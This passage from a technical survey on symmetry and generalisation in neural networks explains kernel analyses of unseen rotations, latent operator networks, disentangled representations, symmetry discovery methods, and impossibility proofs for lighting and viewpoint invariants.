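The prediction for a missing picture with label +1 is 1 − ε, so a classifier that uses the sign of the prediction labels the picture correctly if ε is below 1.

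### The formula on four pictures

The smallest case has two digits at two angles, half a turn apart, in the order A₀, B₀, A₁, B₁. Each picture has similarity 1 to itself, a to its two neighbours, which belong to the other class, and b to the picture opposite, which is the same digit after a half turn. The first row of K is (1, a, b, a), and the four eigenvalues are

1 + 2a + b, 1 − b, 1 − b, and 1 − 2a + b.

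With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the eigenvalues are 2.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, and the last belongs to the alternating pattern. Their inverses are 0.4, 1.43, 1.43 and 10, with an average of 3.31, so the error is 10/3.31, or about 3.02. The prediction is −2.02 and the correct label is +1, so the picture is misclassified.

| Similarity to the other class (a) | Similarity to the same class (b) | λ_N | Average inverse eigenvalue | Error | Prediction (correct: +1) |
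|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.31 | 3.02 | −2.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.57 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 50.4 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Solving the regression directly confirms the first row. The weights that reproduce the three training labels are −2.76 for B₀, 4.31 for A₁ and −2.76 for B₁. The prediction for A₀ is then 0.6 × (−2.76) + 0.3 × 4.31 + 0.6 × (−2.76) = −2.02. The missing picture resembles the other digit more than it resembles its own digit after a half turn. Perin and Deny mention a real case, in which an upside-down 4 can look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

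In the second row, the two classes are less alike, and the picture falls just on the correct side of zero. In the third row, the pictures within a class are also more alike, as happens when an orbit contains more angles, spaced more closely, and the error falls again. Perin and Deny find that networks succeed under these two conditions, when classes are well separated and orbits are dense.

The fourth row approaches an invariant network, for which all versions of a digit are the same and b equals 1. The eigenvalue 1 − b then falls to 0 and its inverse grows without limit, so the error goes to 0 even though the classes are as similar as in the first row. The formula therefore includes the symmetry guarantee as a special case, provided the kernel can still distinguish the two classes. For any other kernel, the result depends only on how much the pictures resemble each other. Adding more digits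 that appear at every angle gives the regression more pictures to compare with the missing one, but it doesn't supply the rule that turning a picture leaves its class unchanged.

### How well the theory describes real networks

Real digits don't satisfy the assumptions exactly. The pictures of one digit do not fall halfway between those of another, and some orbits are tighter than others, since a round 0 hardly changes when it turns. Perin and Deny therefore average K along its diagonals until it has the required structure. They acknowledge that nothing justifies this step in advance, and support it by comparing the formula with exact kernel regression on many pairs of digits. The formula agreed well with the regression for fully connected networks with one or five hidden layers and for a CNN with a fully connected last layer. It also agreed well, though less exactly, with networks of ordinary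 width trained in the usual way.

Extending the formula to more examples takes further approximations. With several digits per class, Perin and Deny average the error over all pairs of orbits from different classes, as if the pairs acted independently. The result no longer matches the size of the error, but it still shows which datasets have larger errors. For ten classes, they count a digit as correct only if it is classified correctly against each other class separately. With 13 original digits per class, the predicted accuracy rose with the number of angles much as a trained network's did. Neither curve had a sudden jump that would suggest the network had learned the rotation. Exact kernel regression takes too much computation to go beyond 13 digits per class, so the comparison covers only small datasets.

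A CNN can generalise poorly to unseen positions when its architecture has only part of the symmetry. Perin and Deny tested two CNNs on digits shifted sideways, with wraparound at the image edges. The first passed its feature maps to a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for each position. It did not generalise well to the position missing from training, although its convolutions are equivariant to shifts. The second averaged each feature map over all positions, which makes the whole network invariant, and its error was zero up to rounding.

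On rotated digits, the theory fits this second network worst. The network's errors were very low but not zero, and they matched the formula less closely. Perin and Deny suspect that small patches of a digit look similar at different angles, so averaging over positions gives similar results. When they changed the filters so that neighbouring ones no longer overlapped, the network misclassified some pairs. A network without built-in rotation symmetry can therefore perform well on a missing angle because of details of its architecture, and a small design change can remove that good performance.

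The theory's largest gap is that it assumes a fixed kernel, whereas networks of ordinary width change their internal features during training, and so change which inputs they treat as similar. Perin and Deny accept that such networks might learn a symmetry in some cases, especially with other starting weights, deeper architectures or richer data than MNIST. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. It tested a kernel method that adapts its features to the data. The task was addition modulo 32, in which 20 + 15 gives 3. Several symmetries, including swapping the two numbers, leave the sum unchanged. The training data contained every pair of numbers except those that certain of these symmetries leave in place, as swapping leaves 5 + 5 in place. The method failed on the missing pairs in all four versions of the test. A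 second experiment used a prime number in place of 32 and started with one such symmetry already in the features. The method memorised its training data and generalised only to pairs that this symmetry connects to training pairs.

There is evidence that standard networks can learn some symmetries from data. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) cites a particle physics experiment in which a transformer became invariant to rotations in a plane but not to some other groups, and its own results agree with that pattern. It also cites work in which a fully connected network developed the structure of a convolution after training with a suitable penalty. But no theorem limits the error of such a network at a pose it has not seen, so a designer who relies on a learned symmetry has to test it at those poses.

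Perin and Deny argue that their result is consistent with the common finding that networks prefer simple solutions. "Turning changes nothing" is a very simple rule, but "simple" in those findings usually means smooth, so that nearby inputs get similar outputs. A digit and its half turn are far apart as lists of pixels, and a smooth function can treat them quite differently. Perin and Deny also expect the difficulty to grow when several transformations combine. Eight angles, ten sizes and ten positions make 800 versions of each object, and a network that relies on resemblance needs training examples near each of them.

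### Learning the transformation as an operator

Latent operator methods fall between building a symmetry in and leaving training to find it. The designer assumes that the transformation acts in a simple way on the network's internal representation, or latent space, without specifying how it changes the pixels. The designer then trains the network to find a representation in which this assumption is true.

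Suppose an encoder f turns a picture into a list of numbers, and let φ be a matrix, the operator, that stands for one step of the transformation, for example a turn of 36 degrees. The aim is

f(picture turned k steps) = φᵏ f(picture),

which is equivariance with φ as the action on the representation. In the earlier quarter-turn example with four filter responses, φ was the matrix that moves every entry of a list along by one, and the rotated copies of the filter enforced the equation. Here, the training examples have to do it.

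The method is attractive because φ can be applied repeatedly. Even if training includes only turns of up to two steps in either direction, five applications of φ represent a half turn. A network that has learned the right φ from small turns therefore also represents large ones.

Dinh and Deny, whose ordinary network failed at unseen angles in the first section, trained operator networks on the same digits. Each digit was blue and lay on a random black-and-white checkerboard, which stayed still while the digit moved. Training took four steps:

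1. The program made two versions of each picture, transformed by k₁ and k₂ steps. Both numbers were known.
2. A single-layer encoder turned each version into 70 numbers.
3. The network applied φ⁻ᵏ¹ to the first list and φ⁻ᵏ² to the second, to undo the transformations.
4. Training reduced the distance between the two results and, at the same time, the classification error on the first.

After step 3, both lists should describe the digit in its canonical pose, so the classifier always receives the same kind of input. In one version of the network, φ was fixed. It shifted entries as in the quarter-turn example and required the designer to know how many steps make a full cycle. In the other version, φ started as a random length-preserving matrix and was adjusted by training. A penalty on the difference between φ⁷⁰ and the identity encouraged φ to return its input to the starting values after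 70 applications.

Because the transformation is unknown at test time, the network tries every possible value of k, compares each result with a reference set of 2,000 digits in canonical pose, and uses the k that gives the closest match. The table shows percentage accuracy with this procedure. Training included turns of up to 72 degrees and shifts of up to 4 pixels in either direction. Nines are left out, so guessing would score 11%.

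| Change to the digit | Network | Inside the training range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | No operator | 74.5–79.0 | 25.2–31.7 |
| Rotation | Fixed operator | 86.7–87.0 | 85.8–86.6 |
| Rotation | Learned operator | 85.4–89.3 | 85.6–87.4 |
| Vertical shift | No operator | 78.5–83.3 | 13.6–51.1 |
| Vertical shift | Fixed operator | 93.9–94.2 | 93.6–93.9 |
| Vertical shift | Learned operator | 91.9–94.1 | 91.3–93.1 |
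| Horizontal shift | No operator | 87.5–89.5 | 28.3–80.1 |
| Horizontal shift | Fixed operator | 94.1–94.5 | 89.6–94.3 |
| Horizontal shift | Learned operator | 92.2–94.2 | 71.7–93.0 |

For rotations and vertical shifts, both operators were almost as accurate outside the training range as inside it. Dinh and Deny also write that the operator networks stay above 90% for shifts far outside the range, but their own figures for horizontal shifts don't bear this out. The learned operator's accuracy fell from 92.4% at 6 pixels to 82.9% at 10 and 71.7% at 14. (These figures use the single closest match. Dinh and Deny also give results for a vote among 3 or 10 matches, but there the learned operator's rows for vertical and horizontal shifts are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.)

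Part of this loss comes from the operator itself. Even when the network received the true shift, accuracy at 14 pixels was only 83.7%, compared with 95.6–96.0% inside the training range. Each application of φ shifts by 2 pixels, so a 14-pixel shift takes seven applications, and any small error in φ accumulates. Likewise, an operator that turned by 37 degrees instead of 36 would be five degrees off after a half turn. Group theory guarantees that repeated small steps reach every angle, but only if the step is exact.

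For rotations, the operator was accurate, but finding the angle was less reliable. With the true angle, both versions scored 95–96% everywhere. In a separate test, the search found the correct angle for only 71.5% of digits, and classification accuracy was 87.0%, which fell to 76.1% with a reference set of 100 digits and rose to 88.7% with one of 5,000. The search also slows as the number of possible transformations and the reference set grow.

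Dinh and Deny describe the periodicity penalty as a weak assumption, because 70 is much larger than the true cycle and they did not tailor it to each transformation. However, 70 is a multiple of both true cycle lengths, 10 for rotations and 14 for shifts, so a correct operator satisfies the penalty exactly. With a cycle of 12 steps, 70 applications would end two steps short of a full cycle, and the penalty would push training away from the correct operator. The experiments don't show how much this would matter.

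The last test used held-out combinations of shifts, on which the ordinary network had failed. With 14 positions per axis, there are 196 combinations, and training included at most the 27 that involve no more than one axis. The network used one encoder and one operator for each axis, stacked in sequence. Accuracy stayed high for most unseen combinations with either the fixed or the learned operator. This test was easier than those in the table because, according to the appendix, the shifts were known and the network did not have to search for them.

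These experiments used small digits, and a designer could have built in the symmetry for shifts and rotations of a flat picture. The method would be most useful for transformations that have no formula in pixels, such as turning a solid object. Dinh and Deny cite earlier work in which latent operators imitated such turns, but they don't know how many layers the encoder would need, which form the operator should take, or how far beyond its training range it can be trusted. Training also needs pairs of pictures whose relation is known. The program that produced the digit pairs supplied this information, but a collection of photographs usually lacks it.

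### Representations with a separate part for each factor

Latent operators are among the methods that aim for disentangled representations, in which each part of the representation corresponds to one factor of variation. In the symmetry-based version, each factor has its own group of transformations, and each group changes only its own part of the representation. If the groups also act by matrices, as φ does, the result is linear symmetry-based disentanglement (LSBD).

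Such representations should help with held-out combinations. Suppose the training pictures show red arrows pointing in every direction, but yellow arrows pointing only up. A red arrow pointing up becomes a yellow arrow pointing down after two familiar changes, a half turn and a change from red to yellow. A model that has learned both changes could combine them, whereas one that has learned only which pictures are common has no basis for predicting the new arrow.

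In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with LSBD Representations*, Tonnaer tested this expectation on four sets of simple computer-generated pictures. The main model, LSBD-VAE, is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and then reconstructs the picture from them. Each cyclic factor, such as orientation or hue, has its own circle in the representation, and changing the factor should move the encoding around that circle. The model is trained on groups of pictures whose relations are known, which is more help than most applications could provide. Tonnaer compared it with six other autoencoders that lack this structure.

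Two of the datasets, Square and Arrow, have two cyclic factors each. For these, Tonnaer scaled both factors to run from 0 to 1 and removed every picture in which both values were below a threshold r. This removed a quarter of the pictures at r = 0.5 and more than three quarters at r = 0.875, but every value of each factor still appeared in the remaining pictures.

One measure was the likelihood a model assigns to a picture, which is roughly how well the picture fits what the model has learned. All the models assigned a lower likelihood to held-out combinations than to training pictures, and the gap grew with r. LSBD-VAE had some advantage on Square and none on the other three datasets.

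The encoder did better than you would expect from these figures. Tonnaer also measured how closely the encodings follow the intended circles when the factors change. On Square and Arrow, this score hardly got worse for values of r up to 0.5. For Arrow at 0.5, the encodings of unseen combinations were slightly out of line but still correctly arranged. At larger values they began to overlap with those of training pictures, so the model confused the two. The decoder's pictures also became distorted, until neither orientation nor hue was recognisable.

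The other two datasets, dSprites and 3D Shapes, have five and six factors, including the shape of an object. Tonnaer used three kinds of test for them, from easiest to hardest:

- The first removed a small block of combinations defined by several factors at once, such as ellipses of small size, in a certain range of orientations, on one side of the picture. LSBD-VAE reconstructed these fairly well, though sometimes with the wrong shape.
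- The second removed every combination of one shape with a range of another factor, such as all squares in the right half. Tonnaer found that the model placed these objects correctly but drew another shape. For oblong objects in unseen colours, it drew the right colour and usually a sphere.
- The third removed half of the values of one factor altogether, such as all positions in the right half. The model failed to reconstruct pictures with these values.

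In the third result, LSBD-VAE learned the structure of position from only the left half of the picture, and that structure did not extend to the right half. A convolution, by contrast, treats both halves alike whatever the training data contain.

These results agree with earlier research in which highly disentangled models failed on unseen combinations. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) starts from that research and notes that it was unclear which part of the models was responsible. Tonnaer's measurements suggest that the decoder often fails first, while the encoder works if the training data cover enough combinations. That may help explain why Dinh and Deny's networks did well on combined shifts, since they classify directly from the encoding and need no decoder. Their factors were also both shifts, whereas the second test paired position or colour with shape,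 and different shapes are not related by a group of transformations.

### Discovering the group before using it

Another approach is to make the symmetry itself the result of training, in a form that a person can read. Most methods look for a generator, which describes the first tiny step of a continuous transformation. Rotation of the plane has the generator

(x, y) → (−y, x).

Rotating the point (x, y) by a small angle t, in radians, moves it to about (x − ty, y + tx). For example, a rotation of 0.01 moves (3, 4) to about (2.96, 4.03), and repeating such steps gives every rotation. In two dimensions, the matrix that defines these steps, called the generator, has four numbers, here 0, −1, 1 and 0, so discovering the symmetry means estimating four numbers from data.

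Several methods find symmetries by comparing distributions. SymmetryGAN and LieGAN, both reviewed in *Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data* (2025), train one network to propose transformations and another to tell transformed data from the originals. If the second network can't do better than guessing, the proposed transformation preserves the distribution and counts as a symmetry. This is Lawrence and colleagues' detection test, except that the transformation is learned instead of given in advance. Other methods, such as LieGG, train an ordinary predictor first and then work out which transformations leave its output unchanged. A third group learns the symmetry and the predictor together. Augerino does this by learning its range of augmentation, and *LieAugmenter* by learning the augmenting transformations themselves.

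Comparing distributions can reveal only the symmetries along which the data already vary, which is a serious drawback for held-out values. If every photograph of a mug in the dataset is upright, a rotated mug is easy to recognise as altered, so the method rejects rotation as a symmetry. A method that starts from a trained predictor instead finds the symmetries that the network has learned, and Perin and Deny's results suggest that these may not include the one the designer needs.

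The mixed case at the beginning of this section is more promising. If nine classes appear at every angle and the tenth does not, the nine contain enough evidence to estimate the rotation. A standard network trained on this data does not apply the rotation to the tenth class by itself, but the designer can do so through augmentation or by building it into the layers. This works only if the tenth class has the same symmetry as the others. If the classes are digits and only the sixes do not appear at all angles, applying the estimated symmetry would turn sixes into nines.

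Methods that learn symmetries from data are also limited in the kinds they can find. *LieDiscover* (2026) notes that many handle only linear transformations, which a constant matrix can describe. This excludes a transformation that changes x by an amount proportional to x² at each small step. Newer methods search for nonlinear symmetries. LieNLSD, the method in *Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data*, does so from observations without knowing the equations behind them. *Interpretable Discovery of One-parameter Subgroups* (2025) adds that most methods concentrate on compact groups, which are bounded, like rotations and unlike changes of scale. Some methods also require the designer to name a larger group in advance and then find the part of it that the data obey, so they only reduce the designer's work.

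Two proposals connect discovery to the guarantee. *Interpretable Discovery of One-parameter Subgroups* puts the unknown generator inside the predictor, so that the predictor is invariant or equivariant by construction to whatever symmetry training finds. *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (2026) also combines prediction and discovery in one model, and describes the resulting invariance explicitly. A designer can then read off the group and judge whether it makes sense for the task. The proof in the first section applies to the discovered group, including angles absent from training. Whether that group is the right one is still an empirical question, and a slightly wrong generator causes larger errors the further it moves an input, as with Dinh and Deny's learned operator.

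Most of the evidence still comes from artificial data. *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (2026) uses synthetic datasets and simulated physical systems whose symmetries the experimenters control. It warns that conclusions from real data should take account of modelling assumptions, measurement noise and the possibility that the model has the wrong form. A practical safeguard is to collect a few real, labelled examples at the missing poses and use them only to test whether the discovered symmetry holds there. This test set can be too small to train on.

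Sometimes the system can gather the missing evidence itself. In *Disentangled Representation Learning Through Unsupervised Symmetry Group Discovery*, an agent acts on its environment and infers from the results how its actions divide into separate groups. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, the true division can be recovered from such interaction. The method then uses that division to learn an LSBD representation, and the paper tests it in three environments. An agent that can turn a mug over doesn't need someone else's photos of it upside down, but it still has to turn the mug far enough to see the poses that matter.

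## Why the argument does not extend to combinations of semantic factors

A semantic factor is defined by meaning, such as the type of an object or the scene around it, and there is no formula known in advance for changing its value in the input. Many held-out combinations that matter in practice involve semantic factors, such as a cow on a beach when every cow in training stood on grass. The symmetry guarantee does not cover this combination, though it does cover some others.

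### Combinations that the guarantee covers

Quarter turns and reorderings of the red, green and blue channels both act on pictures by known rules. There are four turns and six reorderings. Let r be a turn and c a reordering. If a network is invariant to each group separately, then

f(rcx) = f(cx) = f(x).

The first step uses invariance to turns at the input cx, and the second uses invariance to channel reorderings at x. Turns and reorderings don't affect each other, so together they give 4 × 6 = 24 transformations. An upright orange digit on black has 24 versions because its three channel values all differ. A pure red digit has only 12 because reordering its channels can only make it red, green or blue. If neither turning nor reordering changes the label, the error measured on upright orange digits is also the error on the other 23 versions. For ten digit classes, this extends the guarantee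 from 10 combinations of digit, angle and colour to 240.

The first step needs invariance to turns at cx, which may look like nothing in the training set. Built-in layers provide that. An ordinary network that has seen turned orange digits and upright blue ones may not, as Dinh and Deny found with digits that had moved along both axes. Suppose turning changes the output by at most ε_r and recolouring by at most ε_c. Then

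|f(rcx) − f(x)| ≤ ε_r + ε_c,

but only if the first limit also holds for recoloured digits. A designer who measured ε_r on orange digits alone has no bound for blue ones.

The two groups don't have to commute, so the order of the changes may matter. Mouli and Ribeiro join groups by taking every sequence of their members. Building in quarter turns and upside-down flips this way gives eight transformations, including left–right flips, because an upside-down flip followed by a half turn is a left–right flip. For products of many groups, *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023) gives each group its own equivariant model, feeds that model features that the other groups leave unchanged, and adds the models' outputs.

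Built-in symmetry can cover a held-out combination of factor values even if only one of the factors changes by a known rule. No formula turns a 3 into a 4, but a colour-invariant network can handle a blue 3 if training included 3s of another colour. The guarantee does not hold when none of the factors that would have to change has such a rule.

### Two training sets with the same gap

The following two training sets have the same structure. The shapes lie on a black background.

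| Training pictures | Held-out combinations |
|---|---|
| Red squares, blue circles | Blue squares, red circles |
| Cows on grass, camels on sand | Cows on sand, camels on grass |

In the first set, "red means square" fits the training data just as well as a rule about shape does. Swapping the red and blue channels turns a red square into a blue square and leaves the black background unchanged. A network invariant to that swap must produce the same output for both squares, so no setting of its weights can express the colour rule.

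Suppose a linear model predicts w_s s + w_c c, where s is 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and c is 1 for red and −1 for blue. The target is 1 for squares and −1 for circles. Any weights with w_s + w_c = 1 fit the training data. Ordinary gradient descent starting from zero reaches the smallest such weights, w_s = w_c = ½, which give a blue square a score of ½ − ½ = 0, favoring neither shape. Invariance to swapping red and blue requires the same score for c and −c, so w_c = 0 and w_s = 1, and the blue square gets the correct score of 1.

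Let s be the animal (cow or camel) and c the background (grass or sand). The background fills more of the picture, so suppose its signal is three times as strong and the prediction is w_s s + 3w_c c. The smallest weights that fit the training data are w_s = 0.1 and w_c = 0.3. A cow on sand then scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model classifies it as a camel. Setting w_c to zero would again solve the problem, but a real network receives pixels, and no single pixel or channel represents the background. The designer therefore cannot write down a transformation that changes c but not s.

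As with upright photographs, the training pictures can't confirm the invariance in the first example, so the designer has to know that colour is irrelevant. In the second example, the designer also knows that the ground under a cow doesn't make it a camel, but has no way to express that knowledge as an equation about pictures.

### What a change of background lacks

A quarter turn has four properties that are missing or uncertain when a cow moves from grass to sand. The first is a rule, known in advance, for changing the image. To move the cow, a program would have to find its pixels, which is already a large part of recognising a cow. It would then have to remove the blades of grass in front of the hooves, fill in sand, and adjust the shadow and the light reflected onto the belly.

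The rule also has to be the same for every input. A person with an editing program can move one cow onto sand, but the outline drawn for that cow doesn't fit the next one. The mathematical definition of a group action doesn't require this separately, since it allows any suitable function, including a table that lists the edited version of every photograph. But the guarantee is useful because it applies to new photographs, which no such table would contain.

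The third difficulty is that symmetries must be reversible, and some changes to semantic factors are not. Suppose two photographs of a cow are identical except for a flower in the grass, and a program replaces the grass with the same sand in both. The results are identical, so no rule can recover both originals. Covered objects cause the same problem. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, illustrate this with pictures of two overlapping sprites, which are small flat shapes. The hidden part of the back sprite cannot be determined from one picture. That requires several pictures of the same back sprite, with the front sprite in different places, so that every pixel of the back sprite is visible at least once. Some changes in the world are also irreversible. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled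 Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, give the example of an agent eating an item, an action that belongs to no group of symmetries.

Irreversibility is a less serious problem than the lack of a rule for the transformation, because the proof of the guarantee uses only f(gx) = f(x) and y(gx) = y(x), and neither equation needs an inverse. Converting a picture to greyscale destroys its colour for good, yet a network that first converts every picture to greyscale gives the same answer for a picture and its grey copy. A known way to erase every background would therefore be enough for an invariance guarantee, even though no one could undo it. Inverses do matter for group convolution and orbit averaging, two methods of building in a symmetry. Both rely on the transformation only rearranging the terms of a sum, and a transformation without an inverse can merge two terms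 into one.

The last requirement is that the factor's effect on the label is known. A change of background meets it if the task is to name the animal, but not if the task is to say whether the animal is in its natural habitat. A fish in the sea and a fish on a plate may need different labels, "animal" and "food", although only the surroundings differ. If the factor is the type of object, the label has to change with it. An equivariant network could handle that in principle, but a rule for turning cows into camels would have to specify which camel each cow becomes.

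### Why permuting the values is not enough

The backgrounds in a dataset form a finite list, such as grass, sand and snow, and so do the animals. The permutations of any finite list form a group, so one could object that the argument should extend to these factors too. The answer depends on what the permutations act on, which the symmetry-based definition of disentanglement makes explicit.

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, distinguish three sets. W contains the states of the world, O the observations, here pictures, and Z the internal representations of a model. A process b turns a state into a picture, and the model's encoder h turns the picture into a representation, so f = h∘b leads from W to Z. A group G acts on W and is a direct product G₁ × … × G_n, which means that it splits into subgroups that act independently, for example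 one for position and one for colour. The representation is disentangled with respect to this split if

1. G also acts on Z,
2. f(gw) = g f(w) for every state w and every g in G, and
3. Z splits into parts Z₁, …, Z_n such that G_i changes only Z_i.

In their example, an object moves on a grid whose opposite edges join up, and its colour moves around a circle of hues. With N values per factor, the representation can have one circle each for horizontal position, vertical position and colour. A step to the right turns the horizontal circle by 360/N degrees and leaves the other two unchanged.

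The permutation of grass and sand acts on W. Higgins and colleagues point out that a given f may have no matching action on Z. If f pairs each state with exactly one representation, the action is g·z = f(g·f⁻¹(z)). The same formula for pictures is

g·o = b(g·b⁻¹(o)),

where o is a picture. The formula has three steps: work out the animal and background from the picture, swap the background, and draw the new scene. Whoever had b⁻¹ could read the animal directly from its output and would not need a guarantee about a classifier. The other half, b, has to draw a cow on sand, which is the combination that training lacked. A program can carry out a quarter turn without knowing what the picture shows, but for the background the group action contains most of what the network was supposed to learn.

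The formula also fails if two states produce the same picture, for example when one object hides another. Higgins and colleagues suggest that an agent could remove such ambiguities by moving to look behind things, but a model cannot do this with a stored photograph.

Knowing b⁻¹ would not necessarily supply b. Wiedemer and colleagues gave a network the true position, shape, size and colour of two sprites and trained it to draw the picture. In every training example, one sprite had a fixed standard form and only the other varied. The network fitted these pictures almost perfectly but failed on new pairs of sprites, although it had drawn each sprite of the pair in training. Wiedemer and colleagues also prove that a network can succeed if it knows how the parts combine into a picture, but that is a different kind of assumption from symmetry. Tonnaer's disentangled models, described in the previous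 section, had a similar weakness, since the decoder often failed before the encoder did.

The definition doesn't give a guarantee for unseen combinations either. Condition 2 has to hold for every state, but training can enforce it only on the states that appear in the training data. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) describes the symmetries as acting on hypothetical abstract states, while the model sees only pictures in which position, size and identity are mixed together. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) lets the group act directly on the data. This stronger assumption is reasonable for computer-generated pictures with one distinct picture per combination of factors, but not for photographs of cows.

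### Which permutation?

Even when the list of values is known, still pictures do not determine how the group acts. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove that many worlds can produce the same set of still pictures even though the same symmetries act differently in each. In one world, successive steps along the colour axis lead from red to green to blue, and in another from red to blue to green. Pictures from both worlds show red, green and blue objects. Ten colours can be ordered around a circle in 9!, or 362,880, ways.

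A designer who wants invariance to all permutations of the backgrounds needs to know which pictures differ only in the background, though not the order of the backgrounds. The training set with cows and camels doesn't determine which pictures these are. Two animals and two backgrounds give four scenes, and three swaps act on them: one changes the animal, one changes the background, and one changes both. Combining any two swaps gives the third, so any two generate the same group. The group can therefore be split into two independent factors in three ways. One split gives the animal and the background, and another gives the animal and whether it is in its usual place.

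The training labels rule out invariance to the double swap, because it would give a cow on grass and a camel on sand the same label. They don't distinguish between invariance to the background swap and invariance to the animal swap, because each fits every training picture, as in the linear model. Invariance to the background swap means classifying by animal, and invariance to the animal swap means classifying by background.

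Higgins and colleagues accept that the useful split often cannot be identified from the abstract group alone, and their definition assumes the split is given. They also cite a proof by Locatello and colleagues that disentangled representations cannot be learned without supervision unless the model or the data contain some bias towards the right answer. They suggest that an agent could discover the split by acting on the world and observing what stays the same.

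Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained a network on transitions from a simple world where a disc moves up, down, left and right on a plane with joined edges. Each transition consists of a picture, an action and the next picture. The network learned a matrix for each of the four actions, and the matrices differed from the ideal ones by a mean squared error of around 10⁻⁴. The experiment works because every action can be performed in this world and its result observed. A collection of animal photographs contains no transition in which the same cow walks from a meadow onto a beach.

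### Colour: an exact rule for the whole picture

Colour, lighting and rotation in depth are harder to classify because each involves changes that physics or geometry describes well. Reordering the colour channels is an exact symmetry of the pixel values, but only a few reorderings exist. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) uses a larger group, in which a change of hue is a rotation of the three colour values about the line where red, green and blue are equal. The network uses n hue steps of 360/n degrees and combines them with shifts of the picture.

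The rule is exact for three steps, because a rotation of 120 degrees sends red to green, green to blue and blue to red. A rotation of 60 degrees turns pure red (1, 0, 0) into (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), which no screen can show because a channel can't be negative. Replacing the negative value with zero means the change is no longer exactly reversible, since rotating back gives (0.89, 0.22, 0.22), a paler red than the original. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) notes that the earlier network, which applies the rotation to its first-layer filters, is only approximately equivariant unless it uses one or three steps. It proposes transforming the input picture instead, which leaves noticeably fewer artefacts in the network's internal feature maps with four hue steps.

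All these rules recolour the whole picture. No reordering of channels can turn a red car green and keep the lawn around it green, because red and green would both have to become green. In the earlier example, recolouring the picture changed only the square, because the background was black, which every reordering leaves unchanged. In an ordinary photograph, recolouring one object requires finding it first. The colour of the car is therefore a semantic factor, even though the hue of the whole picture is a symmetric one.

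### Lighting: any two pictures can show one object

*In Search of Illumination Invariants*, by Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, proves that no useful general invariant exists for lighting. The proof considers matte surfaces lit by a single distant lamp. For any two smooth pictures without completely black points, some such surface produces the first picture under one lamp and the second under another. This holds even if the two lamps are chosen in advance, unless the sum of their directions, weighted by strength, points straight along the camera's line of sight.

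For example, let the first lamp shine from the right and the second from the camera, with equal strength, and let I and J be the brightness of the two pictures at a point. The brightness of a matte surface depends on its paint and on how directly it faces the lamp. The paint is the same in both pictures, so it cancels in the ratio I/J, which equals the slope at which the surface falls towards the right. If a point has brightness 0.3 in the first picture and 0.6 in the second, the surface there falls by half a unit for each unit of distance to the right. Adding up the slopes along each row gives the shape, and the paint can then be worked out from either picture. Since the surface always falls towards the first lamp, no part of it casts a shadow on another.

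The first picture could be a photograph of a cow and the second a photograph of a camel. If a function's value does not change with the lighting on any matte object, it must give both pictures the same value. The same is true of any two pictures, so the function must be constant. The proof leaves out light that bounces between parts of the surface, but Chen and colleagues extend it to that case for continuous functions.

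Some features of pictures are still fairly stable when the light changes. Chen and colleagues measured more than 20 million brightness gradients in 1,280 images of 20 objects and found that the direction in which brightness changes at a point is fairly insensitive to the direction of the light. They used this to compare faces. But it is a statistical regularity of ordinary objects and has exceptions, so it doesn't guarantee stability in every picture.

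### Rotation in depth: a group that acts on the object

As the earlier example of two cars showed, rotations in space act on an object but not on a photograph of it. *Transformation Properties of Learned Visual Representations* adds that a tiny movement can reveal something very bright, so the failure also occurs with small rotations.

It is a separate question whether some function of a photograph could still ignore the viewpoint. Moses and Ullman (1992), in *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes*, answer it for objects that consist of points in space, viewed from far away so that perspective plays no role. They prove that a function with the same value for every view of each possible object is constant. Take an object with points A₁, A₂, A₃ and another with points B₁, B₂, B₃, and replace one point at a time:

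(A₁, A₂, A₃) → (B₁, A₂, A₃) → (B₁, B₂, A₃) → (B₁, B₂, B₃).

Neighbouring objects in this chain differ in the position of one point. Viewed along the line through that point's old and new positions, the two objects produce the same picture, because both positions fall on the same spot. The function must therefore have the same value for both objects, and so for every object in the chain, from the first to the last.

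The function is still constant even if it is wrong from some directions, as long as those directions for an object and its close neighbours together cover less than about 14% of all directions. Moses and Ullman also prove a version for grey-level pictures in which both lighting and viewpoint vary. Burns, Weiss and Riseman (1993) show in *View variation of point-set and line-segment features* that no general view invariants exist for any number of points under true perspective either.

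A viewpoint-invariant function can sometimes tell objects apart if the class of objects is restricted. If all objects are mirror-symmetric, the lines that join matching points on the left and right are parallel, so a change of viewpoint shortens them all by the same factor. If the outer corners of a mask's eyes are 9 cm apart and the corners of its mouth 6 cm, the ratio is 1.5 from every angle at which both distances are visible. Moses and Ullman prove that such a function can use only these ratios to tell symmetric objects apart. But if the class consists of all objects close to one prototype, such as all small variations of an average face, including asymmetric ones, every invariant function on the class is again constant.

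The rotation group also shows why factors that seem separate may not be. Turning an upward-pointing arrow 90 degrees about a left–right axis and then 90 degrees about a front–back axis gives a different result from the opposite order. Higgins and colleagues conclude that no representation can be disentangled into separate rotations about three axes, although rotation as a whole can be separated from colour. The composition argument for scanned objects still holds, because it covers every sequence of rotations whether or not the order matters.

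### How far the proofs reach

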